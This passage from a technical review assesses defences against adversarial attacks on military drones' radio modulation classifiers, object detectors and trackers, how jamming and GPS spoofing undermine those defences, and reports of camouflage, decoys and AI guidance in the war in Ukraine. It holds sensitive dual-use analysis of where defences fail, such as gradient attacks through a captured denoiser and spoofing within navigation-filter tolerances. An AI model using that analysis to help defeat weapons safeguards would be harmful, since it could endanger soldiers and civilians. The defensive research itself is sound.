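Liu and colleagues' own defence resembles patch removal in that it cleans the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. They train a denoising network on mixtures of a genuine signal $x$ and random noise $n$:

$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,n$$

The mixture ranges from pure noise at $t=0$ to pure signal at $t=1$. The network learns to predict the genuine signal from the mixture and $t$. In use, it takes the received radio signal and a chosen value of $t$, treats any perturbation as noise, and passes its estimate of the genuine signal to the classifier. A lower value makes the network remove more noise.

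The researchers used the RadioML 2018.01a signals with an SNR of 10 dB, in 24 modulations. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after denoising at four of the nine settings they tried.

| Setting $t$ | Unaltered signals | Projected gradient descent, weakest | Momentum attack, strongest | DeepFool, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 28.8% | 34.2% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 25.8% | 50.5% |
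| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 22.8% | 60.1% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 19.2% | 71.5% |

At 0.70, the classifier did slightly better on signals altered by projected gradient descent than on unaltered ones. The denoiser had removed most of the attack's effect, but also much of the detail that distinguishes one modulation from another.

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 as a compromise for all attacks. Accuracy on unaltered signals is more than ten percentage points lower at this setting than at 0.90. They chose the value after considering accuracy on both unaltered and attacked signals, although they describe the defence as needing no information about the attack. Someone facing an unfamiliar attack would have less information for choosing the value.

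The defence did better than adversarial training under every attack in the comparison. Under the strongest DeepFool attack, accuracy was 60.1%, about twice the 30.2% achieved with adversarial training. Against projected gradient descent, the reported relative improvement was at least 20.58%, which is only about six or seven percentage points because the accuracies were low. Against the momentum attack, the smallest relative improvement was 4.09%.

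The denoiser also took less time to train, at 1.21 hours on a graphics processor compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training, because it needs only genuine signals.

The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker who has a copy can calculate gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together. Liu and colleagues report no such attack. Their results are evidence that the defence works against an opponent who doesn't know about it, but an opponent who captures a vehicle could obtain both networks.

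### Preparing a classifier for new signals

Owfi and colleagues try to prepare a classifier for attacks and environments that differ from its training data. The results below come from their test across the two RadioML datasets, described earlier.

Before deployment, they use meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters $\theta$ that the classifier can adapt quickly. Each training task $i$ pairs an attack method with a substitute network. The classifier first takes a small step towards solving the task, and the second step then improves the starting parameters according to how well the adapted versions do on new examples:

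$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the steps, and "support" and "query" refer to the examples used for adapting and for checking.

After deployment, domain adaptation adjusts the classifier to the new signals. A second network uses the classifier's internal features to predict whether a signal comes from the old or the new data set. Training rewards the classifier for making this prediction harder, which pushes it towards features that the two sets share.

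| Training before deployment | Error rate without adaptation | Ten labelled examples, ordinary retraining | Ten labelled examples, domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signals only | 79.6% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning with attacks | 53.6% | 45.2% | 39.1% |

The table counts labelled examples for each modulation. Both parts of the method helped. After meta-learning, the classifier needed 5 labelled examples of each modulation and 0.46 seconds of domain adaptation to reach roughly the same accuracy as it did with 15 examples and 1.75 seconds after ordinary adversarial training. Preparation with meta-learning took longer, 610 seconds instead of 420.

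The claim that the classifier resisted unseen attacks needs some qualification, because every attack method in the final test must also have appeared in training. Owfi and colleagues combined five methods with eleven substitute networks and kept five of the 55 pairs for the final test, which left at least six pairs per method for training. Only the data set and the combinations of method and network were new.

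Another limitation is that the labelled examples come from pilot signals, which are known transmissions from a cooperating radio. A drone can use these to check its own link, but it won't get labels from an opponent's transmitter. The labelled examples in the experiment also carried the perturbation, so the classifier could adapt to the attack as well as to the new surroundings.

### Removing the most harmful samples

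Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, use a method for explaining a network's decisions to find the parts of a signal that mislead it. The method assigns each input number a Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much that number contributes to the correct answer:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

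Here $F$ is the set of all input numbers, and $f(S)$ is the network's score for the correct label when it receives only the numbers in $S$. The formula averages the effect of adding number $i$ over all combinations of the others. A 128-sample signal has 256 numbers, so the exact average would require about $6\times10^{76}$ combinations. Dong and colleagues therefore approximate it from gradients.

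A separate network first checks whether the signal has been attacked. If it detects an attack, the software removes the sample positions with the most negative average values, and a version of the classifier retrained on signals shortened this way assigns the label. The detection network correctly identified about 97% of unaltered signals as unaltered.

In simulations with the 2016 RadioML dataset at SNRs above 7 dB, the defence raised accuracy by about 25%, 51% and 34% under the strongest versions of three gradient attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small but effective change, it beat the other defences by more than 20%. Ordinary adversarial training did comparatively well when the attack matched the one used in training, but random smoothing did better than adversarial training against Carlini–Wagner.

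However, the defence can choose which positions to remove only if it has labelled signals altered by the same attack. Dong and colleagues used 330. With only 40, accuracy fell by 8.7% under the strongest attack tested in that comparison. The positions also have to remain harmful from one signal to the next, so an attacker could make the choice obsolete by changing the perturbation after the labelled transmissions.

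None of the four radio studies reports a test with a transmitted perturbation or with an attack designed against the complete defence. Yang and Sahay describe the 2018 RadioML signals as recorded over the air, and Owfi and colleagues describe simulated radio paths, but in both cases the researchers added the perturbations in software. The defences remain untested against the fading, clock differences and receiver effects discussed earlier, which can weaken an attack but also make genuine signals harder to classify.

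### Computing time on the vehicle

Defences that change only the training add no computation in flight, but masking, ensembles and smoothing require many network runs for each image. The table uses assumed values of 5 milliseconds for each run and 15 metres per second for the drone's speed.

| Method | Runs per picture | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector, with or without special training | 1 | 5 ms | 0.08 m |
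| Ensemble of 15 networks | 15 | 75 ms | 1.1 m |
| One round of masking with 36 positions | 36 | 180 ms | 2.7 m |
| Randomised smoothing with 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 5 s | 75 m |

At 20 frames per second, only the single detector finishes within the 50 milliseconds available for each frame. A graphics processor can handle several copies at once, so actual times may be shorter. But a small vehicle's processor may have little spare capacity, and each additional run uses battery energy.

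PatchBlock cleans the picture on the computer's main processor, so it doesn't compete for the graphics processor. While the detector works on one frame, the main processor can clean the next. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that PatchBlock uses less time and energy per picture than competing defences, and describe its effect on the whole system as negligible.

The detector can't start on a frame until cleaning is complete. If cleaning took 200 milliseconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 3 metres before detection began. The frame rate would also fall to five per second unless several processor cores cleaned different frames at once, which wouldn't remove the delay for each frame.

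There is little evidence of how these defences perform on the vehicles' small onboard computers. Liu and colleagues ran their radio experiments on a workstation with a desktop graphics card, and compared training times but not the time needed to clean a signal. Chen and Chu note that defences used in flight require compressed models. Compression changes a network's parameters, so testing the full-size version doesn't establish how well the compressed one resists an attack.

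### Why trackers are harder to protect

Most of these defences protect the label a model assigns. But a tracker's main output is the position and size of a box, and an attack can change either without changing the label. A proof that an image will still be classified as "person" doesn't guarantee that the box surrounds the whole person rather than a small figure printed on an umbrella.

A proof for the box in a single frame wouldn't be enough either, because the tracker uses its last result to decide where to look next. If a defence guaranteed that no attack could shrink the box by more than 2% per frame, the box could still shrink to $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, of its original size after 100 frames, which is five seconds at 20 frames per second. A useful guarantee would have to cover the whole sequence, including how the drone's movement changes later frames.

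Adversarial training is also more complicated for trackers than for classifiers. Each picture used to train a classifier has one correct label, but a tracker has to follow whatever object the operator selects, including types that never appeared in training, and the harm from an attack may develop only over many frames. Training would therefore have to simulate attacks on whole video sequences, and perhaps the drone's response as well, which would take far more work than altering single pictures.

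A slow defence can make a tracker lose its target even when there is no attack. If masking takes 180 milliseconds per frame, the vehicle crossing the view in the earlier example moves about 21 pixels in that time and may leave the region that the tracker searches.

Consistency checks suit trackers better because they examine changes over time, but all three checks tested against the patterned umbrella had serious weaknesses. Woo and Lee also recommend consistency checks for aerial video, and searching for abnormal patterns on vehicles.

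## How jamming and spoofing weaken the defences

Most of the defences described so far were tested on intact images or fairly strong radio signals. Some of the assumptions behind them fail when an opponent jams, spoofs or crowds the vehicle's radio links, satellite navigation and sensors.

| Defence | What it relies on | What jamming or spoofing changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising a radio signal | A noise level close to the chosen setting | The noise rises and varies | Inferred |
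| Disagreement within an ensemble | Copies that disagree mainly about altered inputs | Plain noise also causes disagreement | Measured with noise, not with a jammer |
| Rejecting unusual signals | Genuine signals that look familiar | Genuine signals look unusual | Inferred |
| Randomised smoothing | A clear majority for one label | The votes spread over several labels | Calculated |
| Adapting to new signals | Labelled examples from a cooperating radio | The examples do not arrive | Inferred |
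| Human confirmation | A working link | The link fails | Reported from the war in Ukraine |
| Checking satellite positions | False positions that stand out | Small errors pass the check | Shown in experiments |
| Cleaning or masking camera images | An intact picture and enough time | Nothing directly, if the model is on board | Inferred |

### A strong jammer and a weak signal

Before a receiver digitises a signal, an automatic gain control adjusts the amplification to keep the input within the converter's range. A strong jammer forces the gain down, which also shrinks the signal of interest. Ma, Yan and Wang (2026), in *Combating Suppressive Jamming with Dynamic Agile Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface Antenna Array (DARISAA)*, explain that a weak signal can then fall below the smallest difference the converter can register. They say that the jamming in such conditions can be up to 90 dB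 stronger than the signal.

An ideal converter with $b$ bits has a usable range of about $6.02b+1.76$ dB, or 62 dB for ten bits. If a jammer $J$ decibels stronger than the signal fills that range, the signal's margin over the converter's own noise is

$$\mathrm{SNR}\approx 62-J$$

The converter has 1,024 steps. When a jammer is 40 dB stronger than the signal, the signal spans about ten of those steps and is about 22 dB above the converter's noise. At 60 dB, the signal spans about one step and is 2 dB above the noise. At 90 dB, it is 28 dB below the noise.

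A margin of 22 dB is higher than that of the best signals in the 2016 RadioML set, so a jammer 10,000 times as strong as the signal may do a classifier little harm if it uses another frequency and software filters it out after digitisation. If the two overlap in frequency, the filter can't separate them, and the jammer stays 40 dB above the signal. The 22 dB estimate leaves out other noise and the reserve that designers keep for sudden peaks. But filtering also removes some of the converter's noise, which adds about 10 dB to the margin for a signal that occupies a tenth of the digitised band.

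Seven more bits would make up for the 40 dB, but would require substantially more power and hardware. Turning up the gain instead doesn't help. *Fundamental Limits for Jammer-Resilient Communication in Finite-Resolution MIMO* (2024) explains that a strong jammer overloads a converter with a small range, while a converter with a large range adds quantization noise that hides the signal.

The remaining option is to weaken the jamming signal before it reaches the converter. Ma, Yan and Wang simulated an antenna that adjusts itself to reduce reception from the jammer's direction. They also cite an earlier eight-element array that reduced the jamming by 20 dB, which would raise the margin in the example from 22 to 42 dB. With the usual spacing of half a wavelength, eight elements at 2.4 GHz span about 44 cm, which is large for a small drone. The jammer's direction relative to the antenna also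 changes whenever the drone turns. The earlier array also disturbed the amplitude and phase of its output, which could cause a distribution shift for a classifier trained on ordinary I/Q samples.

### Classifiers and their defences in noise

*Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Using GRU Networks* (2026) reports that, in a simple task with three modulations, a classifier was right 96.5% of the time at an SNR of 10 dB and 55.3% at −10 dB, where guessing would give 33%. With the ten-bit converter, jammers 52 and 72 dB stronger than the signal would produce these SNRs. In free space, a jammer makes up that 20 dB difference by coming ten times closer. Applying the accuracy figures to jamming assumes that the converter's noise affects the classifier like the random noise in the test.

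Better networks help least when the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is lowest. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) found only small differences between models below −10 dB, because the noise had corrupted the features that distinguish the modulations. Noise also affected a classifier of small drones described in *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025). The classifier reached 96.3% at an SNR of 25 dB and did worse as the SNR fell, in a test without interference from other devices.

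Some denoising methods improve accuracy at moderate noise levels. In *Cross-Validated Cross-Channel Self-Attention and Denoising for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Suman and Qu (2026) built noise removal into the classifier and tested it on 24 modulations at SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. Between −8 and 2 dB, the classifier beat three other models by 2.3%, 3% and 14%. Its average accuracy across all SNRs was 62.6%. Suman and Qu remove noise late in the network because removing it early can delete weak details that distinguish one modulation from another. Their method is designed for noise, so these gains are only weak evidence that it would resist optimised perturbations.

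By contrast, Liu and colleagues tested their denoiser only at 10 dB. Its setting $t$ reflects how much noise it should expect. If signal and noise have equal power before mixing, the ratio of signal to noise in the mixture is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{t}{1-t}$$

decibels. The chosen setting of 0.85 corresponds to 15 dB. If jamming added as much noise as there is signal, the matching setting would be 0.50, well below the lowest value they tried, 0.70. Even at a constant SNR, the best setting fell from 0.80 to 0.75 as projected gradient descent grew stronger. Under jamming that changes from second to second, the setting would have to change too.

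Randomised smoothing keeps its mathematical guarantee in noise, but the guarantee covers only smaller perturbations. In the earlier example, the winning label received 90% of the votes and the certified radius was 0.32. If jamming reduces that share to 60% and the runner-up receives 40%, the radius falls to 0.06. The largest perturbation covered then has about 1/25 of the previous energy.

Yang and Sahay examined uncertainty at low signal-to-noise ratios. At −10 dB, a Bayesian network, which treats its parameters as uncertain, gave intervals of almost zero width for most of its wrong labels, so the intervals gave no warning of those errors. Their ensemble of 15 networks gave wider intervals. This is evidence that an ensemble's intervals can help show when its labels are unreliable in noise. But if both noise and attacks widen the intervals, a wide interval is not enough to tell which is present.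 The safest response is to report no label, which makes deception harder but lets a jammer stop the classifier from producing labels.

Noise does not necessarily hide a perturbation. If the jammer is 60 dB above the signal and the perturbation is 10 dB below it, the perturbation is 8 dB weaker than the converter's noise. In a linear classifier with 256 inputs, a perturbation perfectly aligned with the weights would still shift the score about six times as far as the noise typically does. Real perturbations are rarely so well aligned, and an opponent who can jam the classifier has less need of one.

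### Alarms that jamming sets off

Jamming is a problem for any defence that treats abnormal inputs as attacks, because it makes ordinary inputs look abnormal. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) tests a modulation classifier that refuses to label unfamiliar signals. A second classifier scores the network's internal features for each modulation, and the system rejects the signal if the highest score is below a threshold. The researchers used an adaptive attack, calculating their universal perturbation against the complete system. With a perturbation as strong as the background noise, accuracy was almost 20% higher than without the defence.

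They set the threshold so that the system rejected 10% of the genuine signals it had labelled correctly, and tested it only at 10 dB. No measurement shows how jamming would change that share, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. If the highest scores of genuine signals follow a bell curve and noise lowers every score by one standard deviation, the share of rejected signals rises from 10% to 39%. At two standard deviations, it reaches 76%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount would bring the share back to 10%, but would also let through altered signals that the old threshold stopped.

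Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem for video because there are so many frames. At 20 frames per second, a rate of 5% per frame produces an average of one false alarm a second. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces this to about one every seven minutes if the frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so false alarms tend to come in bursts, and the three-frame rule removes fewer of them. If damage on a jammed video link raised the rate to 50%, three false alarms in a row would occur more than once a second even if the frames were independent.

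Most alarms would also be false, because attacks are rare. If one frame in a thousand contains an attack, and the detector catches 90% of those frames but also flags 5% of clean frames, only about 2% of alarms are genuine. An operator who sees so many false alarms will probably start to ignore all alarms, and a drone that stops at each one can't complete its task.

Jamming is easier to recognise than an adversarial example. *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a detector for cellular networks that counts the measurements a receiver completes. Strong jamming can reduce the count to zero, which always triggers an alarm. A vehicle could use such a warning to make its anomaly detector more tolerant while the jamming lasts, but an opponent could then jam the vehicle to weaken the anomaly detector.

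### What the vehicle loses with its links

A lost link removes human confirmation first. According to UNN, the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point uses two forms of human control. Either a person takes part in the critical decision, or the system carries out some stages itself while an operator watches and can intervene. Both need a link at the moment of decision, and once it fails, an operator who was only watching can no longer stop the vehicle. An expert in the same survey warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could endanger its own side or civilians if an error occurs on the way.

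An operator can confirm the target before the link fails, for example by drawing a box around it on the screen, as Wilson and Donnelly describe for small drones in Ukraine. This protects against choosing the wrong target at first but not against a later error.

Losing a ground computer matters most for the slow defences, since a small vehicle may be unable to run the model on dozens of masked copies of each picture in time. Two drones that see a car from different sides could expose a pattern that works from only one side, but they also need a link to exchange their results. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists image comparison as a defence against false satellite signals and false messages, but notes that it depends heavily on links to the ground or to other drones.

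Model updates matter more on longer missions. A drone that flies for 20 minutes can receive a new model by cable before take-off. A boat that stays at sea for weeks would have to keep using an old model, even if an opponent had captured a copy and used it to build an attack.

Jamming can also block the known transmissions that a classifier uses to adapt. The classifier that Owfi and colleagues trained had an error rate of 46.5% after adapting to only five labelled examples of each modulation, compared with 53.6% without adaptation. Blocking these examples would probably raise the error rate back towards 53.6%, but the researchers did not test this.

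### Position and time

Satellite navigation gives a vehicle its position and an accurate time, and checks between vehicles may need both. To compare two detections of the same car, two drones convert their bounding boxes into ground coordinates. If their positions are wrong by 20 m relative to each other, they can't reliably distinguish cars parked 5 m apart.

Motion sensors can replace satellite positions only briefly. A constant error of $a$ in measured acceleration produces a position error of $\tfrac12at^2$ after $t$ seconds. For an error of 0.01 m/s², that is 18 m after one minute and 450 m after five. Wilson and Donnelly list camera-based methods that limit this error, such as tracking the ground's apparent movement and matching the terrain to stored data.

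Timing errors affect radio checks much sooner than visual ones. A clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by one microsecond every second, and a radio wave travels 300 m in a microsecond. Without a shared time reference, receivers on separate vehicles that locate a transmitter by comparing arrival times could therefore be wrong by hundreds of metres after one second. The same clock takes about 17 minutes to drift by a millisecond, and a car at 15 metres per second moves only 1.5 cm in a millisecond, so two cameras can still compare what they see.

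Spoofing, unlike jamming, gives the vehicle a position that looks valid but is wrong. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) studied a drone whose neural network chooses a flight direction from three inputs: an image of distances to obstacles, the distance to the destination and its direction. The network combines these inputs, so the same obstacles can lead to different commands when the destination appears to be elsewhere. A false satellite position can thus interfere with obstacle avoidance even when the obstacle image is genuine and contains no patches for defensive software to remove.

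The autopilot in the study compares each satellite reading with a prediction from the drone's motion and ignores the reading if the difference is too large. Because genuine readings also contain errors, the check has to accept small differences. Jung and colleagues report that spoofing remained feasible within those limits. For the attack without the check, they assume the attacker knows the obstacle image, which would be difficult in practice.

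Jamming can make this kind of check more tolerant. Many navigation filters accept a reading $z$ if

$$|z-\hat z|\le k\,s$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted position, $s$ the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty and $k$ a fixed factor. While jamming blocks satellite signals, $s$ grows. With $k=3$, a rise in uncertainty from 2 to 20 m widens the accepted error from 6 to 60 m. An independent position from terrain matching would keep the limit tighter, as long as the software doesn't use the suspect satellite position to choose which part of the map to search.

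### When several sensors help

Radio jamming doesn't normally disable a camera, so combining different sensors is still useful when the links fail. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes checks that compare camera images with readings from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A printed pattern may make a detector miss a car, but the lidar still measures the car's shape. Both sensors can share an onboard clock and computer, so the comparison needs neither a link nor satellite time. According to the survey, defences against visual spoofing still have significant limits in real use.

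The benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together. If each misses a vehicle 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. Suppose that fog or smoke blinds both sensors in a share $q$ of cases. If their individual miss rates are otherwise $m_1$ and $m_2$, the chance that both miss is

$$P=q+(1-q)\,m_1m_2$$

It rises to 13.6% when $q=10\%$. A second camera of the same kind would add even less, because the same glare or pattern can affect both. Radio links and satellite navigation are also poor backups for each other, since wideband jamming can block both at once.

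### Onboard vision and fibre-optic control

A vehicle that recognises objects and navigates by camera gives a jammer much less to attack, which is the best argument against treating lost links as decisive. But the vehicle then depends almost entirely on the camera and its neural network, so darkness, fog or unfamiliar terrain can leave it unable to find either its target or its own position.

Fibre-optic control keeps the operator involved during jamming, because the drone unreels a thin cable that carries video and commands without radio. The operator can notice when the vision model marks an object wrongly, and a larger computer on the ground can check the video. The cable limits the drone's range, can snag or break, and adds weight that could go to batteries or sensors. It also doesn't protect a radio receiver on the same drone, so jamming can still degrade the signals that the receiver's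 classifier uses.

### Tests that combine jamming and adversarial inputs

To find out whether jamming makes an adversarial attack worse, researchers need results for four conditions: no interference, jamming alone, the attack alone and both together. If the error rates are 5%, 25%, 40% and 60%, the two effects add up. If the combined rate is 80% instead, jamming has made the attack more harmful. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this comparison.

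Yang and Sahay added perturbations at many SNRs, always 5 dB stronger than the noise, and found that their ensemble did best at both high and low SNRs. By their formula, at an SNR of −10 dB the perturbation is 15 dB stronger than the received signal, so it resembles jamming more than a small alteration. Their tests used random background noise, with no separate jammer. Owfi and colleagues combined attacks with a change of data set, also without a jammer.

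*CITADEL* (2026) combines jamming and adversarial attacks most directly, but it tests whether adversarial inputs can hide jamming from a detector. The detector monitors industrial wireless networks using estimates of how the radio path changes a signal. It detected all 18 known jamming scenarios and 97.1% of anomalies in 15 new ones, with false alarms in 0.4% of cases. Attacks that used the detector's gradients evaded it less than 2% of the time, and those from the strongest published attack generator did so less than 5% of the time on average. These results suggest that a jamming detector can withstand adversarial inputs, at least in a factory network.

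None of these experiments jams a moving vehicle's receiver or satellite navigation while also attacking its model with an optimised pattern or signal. Armed forces and manufacturers may have run such tests without publishing them.

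## Battlefield reports from Ukraine

In mid-2026, pictures of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes appeared online. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, linked the paint to Ukraine's "middle strike" campaign, in which drones attack trucks and other military supplies up to 200 km behind the front. Some of these drones, such as the US-made Hornet, reportedly use AI to pick out vehicles for an operator, and experts think the stripes are meant to confuse the AI.

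### What the stripes might do to a detector

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns from labelled pictures which colours, patterns and textures go with each label. Green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion, are obvious cues for a Russian truck. If the stripes are missing from the training pictures, he said, they would certainly affect the detector. Designers can't simply make the model more tolerant, because a model trained on military buses should not start reporting school buses.

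Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, likewise said that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", making it a deliberate distribution shift. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, but the Russians could then change the paint. A truck with black-and-white swirls has already appeared. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said that Russian forces continually test new camouflage and Ukraine adapts each time, but he would not discuss specifics.

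The nearest published figure for the speed of this cycle comes from a model that recognises sounds. The team behind Ukraine's Zvook microphone network needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to retrain its model, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS. Pictures of striped trucks could take longer to collect if only a few trucks carry each pattern.

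De Cubber and Humphreys gave expert opinions, not test results. Neither RFE/RL's article nor the other accounts of the war discussed below report a measured effect on detection. They also offer no evidence that anyone optimised the stripes against a model, but an effect is plausible even without optimisation, since random roof patterns also lowered a detector's confidence in Woo and Lee's software tests. A useful test would compare a striped truck with one painted in a plain but equally unfamiliar colour, to show whether the pattern matters or only the novelty.

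The result would also depend on distance. With the example camera, half-metre stripes would begin to merge into grey at about 200 m. Farther away, the detector would have to recognise an oddly coloured truck, and the pattern would no longer matter. A lens with a narrower field of view would keep the stripes distinct at longer range.

The operator's role limits what the paint can achieve. Brave1's spokesman said that a human always authorises a strike, and Humphreys said that people can easily see through the disguise. On the Hornet, the operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. Stripes could help prevent the software from flagging a truck. This would matter most if one operator supervises several drones and can't watch every picture closely. Once the operator has selected the truck, however, the tracker only has to follow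 it, and bold stripes might make that easier.

### Decoys for people, for radar and for image models

Russia began placing tyres on the wings of parked aircraft before the striped trucks appeared, and photographs of them puzzled observers in 2023. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of concealment, according to RFE/RL. She said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. This is the most direct official statement that a battlefield disguise affects image models, but it included no figures or description of the models. The tyres may also have been meant to confuse long-range missiles that compare a camera image with stored pictures, a method that doesn't require a neural network.

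Unlike striped paint, which makes a real truck look unfamiliar, a good dummy looks like the tanks in the training pictures, so a detector that labels it "tank" is doing what its developers trained it to do. More pictures of real tanks won't help if the camera can't capture any difference, but another sensor might. CSIS describes a thermal camera on a reconnaissance drone made by the US company Skydio that lets an operator judge whether a vehicle has recently been in use.

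The CSIS study is inconsistent about how well models handle decoys and camouflage. Its summary says that AI software counters those that can deceive the human eye, but its discussion of current problems says that inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage confuse both recognition algorithms and human operators. Both statements could be true of different models and decoys, but the study gives no measurements to support either. Ukraine's defence ministry has the means to measure this, because its AI team keeps a separate set of test pictures that includes tanks in camouflage, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. The study reports no scores from that set.

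Other Russian disguises are probably aimed at people. In *Russian jammers target Musk's Starlink to blunt Ukraine drones*, a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, a Ukrainian commander describes hitting water tankers that burned because they contained petrol, and painted-up milk trucks that carried diesel. Pilots control the drones on most of these missions through the Starlink satellite network, so the disguise has to deceive a person watching video. Reuters could not verify the tactics. The examples also include only trucks that the Ukrainians hit, so they leave out any disguise that worked.

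United24 Media's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* reports that the Russian army has also disguised military trucks as civilian ones. This could work on a model too because, as De Cubber explained, designers want it to ignore civilian vehicles. If they respond by widening what the model counts as a military truck, they increase the danger to civilian drivers on the same roads.

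Radar decoys are the best-documented form of deception in the war, but they have little to do with vision models. ABC News' *Operation False Target* reported in November 2024 that more than half of the drones Russia was sending against Ukraine were unarmed but looked the same as armed ones on military radar. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, explains that two decoy types, Gerbera and Parodiya, carry a reflector that gives them a radar signature close to an armed Shahed's.

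These decoys are meant to make the defender waste interceptors. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. A $500,000 interceptor would cost at least 50 times as much as the decoy, but Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drone would cost only a quarter as much as a $10,000 decoy. The number of decoys launched is therefore evidence about the economics of air defence and does not show how easily a neural network mistakes one object for another.

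| Measure | Probably meant to deceive | Evidence of its effect on an image model |
|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks | Image models | Expert opinion |
| Tyres on aircraft | Image models or image-matching missiles | An official's remark, without figures |
| Outlines of aircraft and submarines painted on bases | Incoming missiles | None |
| Inflatable tanks and false guns | People and image models | Conflicting general statements by CSIS |
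| Fuel in milk and water tankers | Pilots | None |
| Gerbera and Parodiya drones | Radar | Not relevant |

Maurin wants armies to deceive automated classifiers. His example is a fake radio call he made from a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. He pretended to be in a trench and called for help, and two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed soldiers coming out to check. The call revealed that Russian troops held the trench, but it deceived human listeners. Maurin writes, "The effect on automated classifiers is my proposal, not an observed result".

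Maurin suggests that a false signature may fool a classifier the first time, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise the fake. Even then, the decoy may use up analysts' attention or computing capacity before the system rejects it. He presents both ideas as hypotheses, although he has a commercial interest in the proposal as the founder of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys.

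### Claims about guidance under jamming

The most widely usable figures for onboard guidance come from a CSIS study that covers events up to the end of 2024. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers, and it does not present the figures as a count from flight records.

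The study's own summaries of this gain do not quite agree. It says that strikes became three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a starting rate of 20%. From 10%, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. It also says that a target now often needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine. If each drone has an independent chance $p$ of success, the average number needed for one hit is

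$$N=\frac{1}{p}$$

An average of eight or nine drones therefore implies a starting rate of 11% to 12.5%. Such differences are unsurprising in estimates from interviews, though they mean the figures indicate a large improvement but not its exact size.

The figures also depend on what counts as a success. CSIS says that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on a specific point. The comparison flights relied on the pilot's skill and on a radio link that Russia could jam. Much of the gain may come from no longer needing either, and the figures do not measure how often the model recognised its target.

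The success rates set a loose limit on how common deception could have been. If 70–80% of flights succeeded, deception caused at most 20–30% to fail, and that share also includes failures from bad weather, broken motors, gunfire and lost targets. The limit applies only to the targets and drones of the time. In 2024 Ukraine began to buy 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year, so Russia had less reason to paint trucks to deceive them than it had in 2026.

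Developers usually describe what a system can do but not how often it succeeds. CSIS reports that a guidance module from the Ukrainian company ZIR System locks on to targets from 1 km away and can follow vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. A 7 m truck at 1 km would be fewer than three pixels long in the example camera's image, so locking on at that range would require a narrower field of view or a higher resolution.

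In LB.ua's interview *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of another Ukrainian developer, The Fourth Law, discusses why jamming may be losing its effect on AI-guided drones and what dummy targets achieve. The introduction also mentions Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The Ukrainian brigade that uses them says they can pick out a target, lock on to it and steer towards it under jamming, with or without a pilot. This description is not enough to calculate a hit rate.

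The Ukrainian drone manufacturer Fire Point uses visual matching with a map to correct the end of a drone's flight. Iryna Terekh, who heads the company, told UNN that she would not say this significantly changes how drones are used, and that the company was mainly still collecting more accurate data.

Claims about Russian systems are no easier to check. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov describes a Shahed variant that identifies targets by itself, without coordinates. Yet in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, called full automation of the Shaheds "only a matter of time". Both statements could be true if Russia had made only a few test flights, but neither shows how well such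 a drone works.

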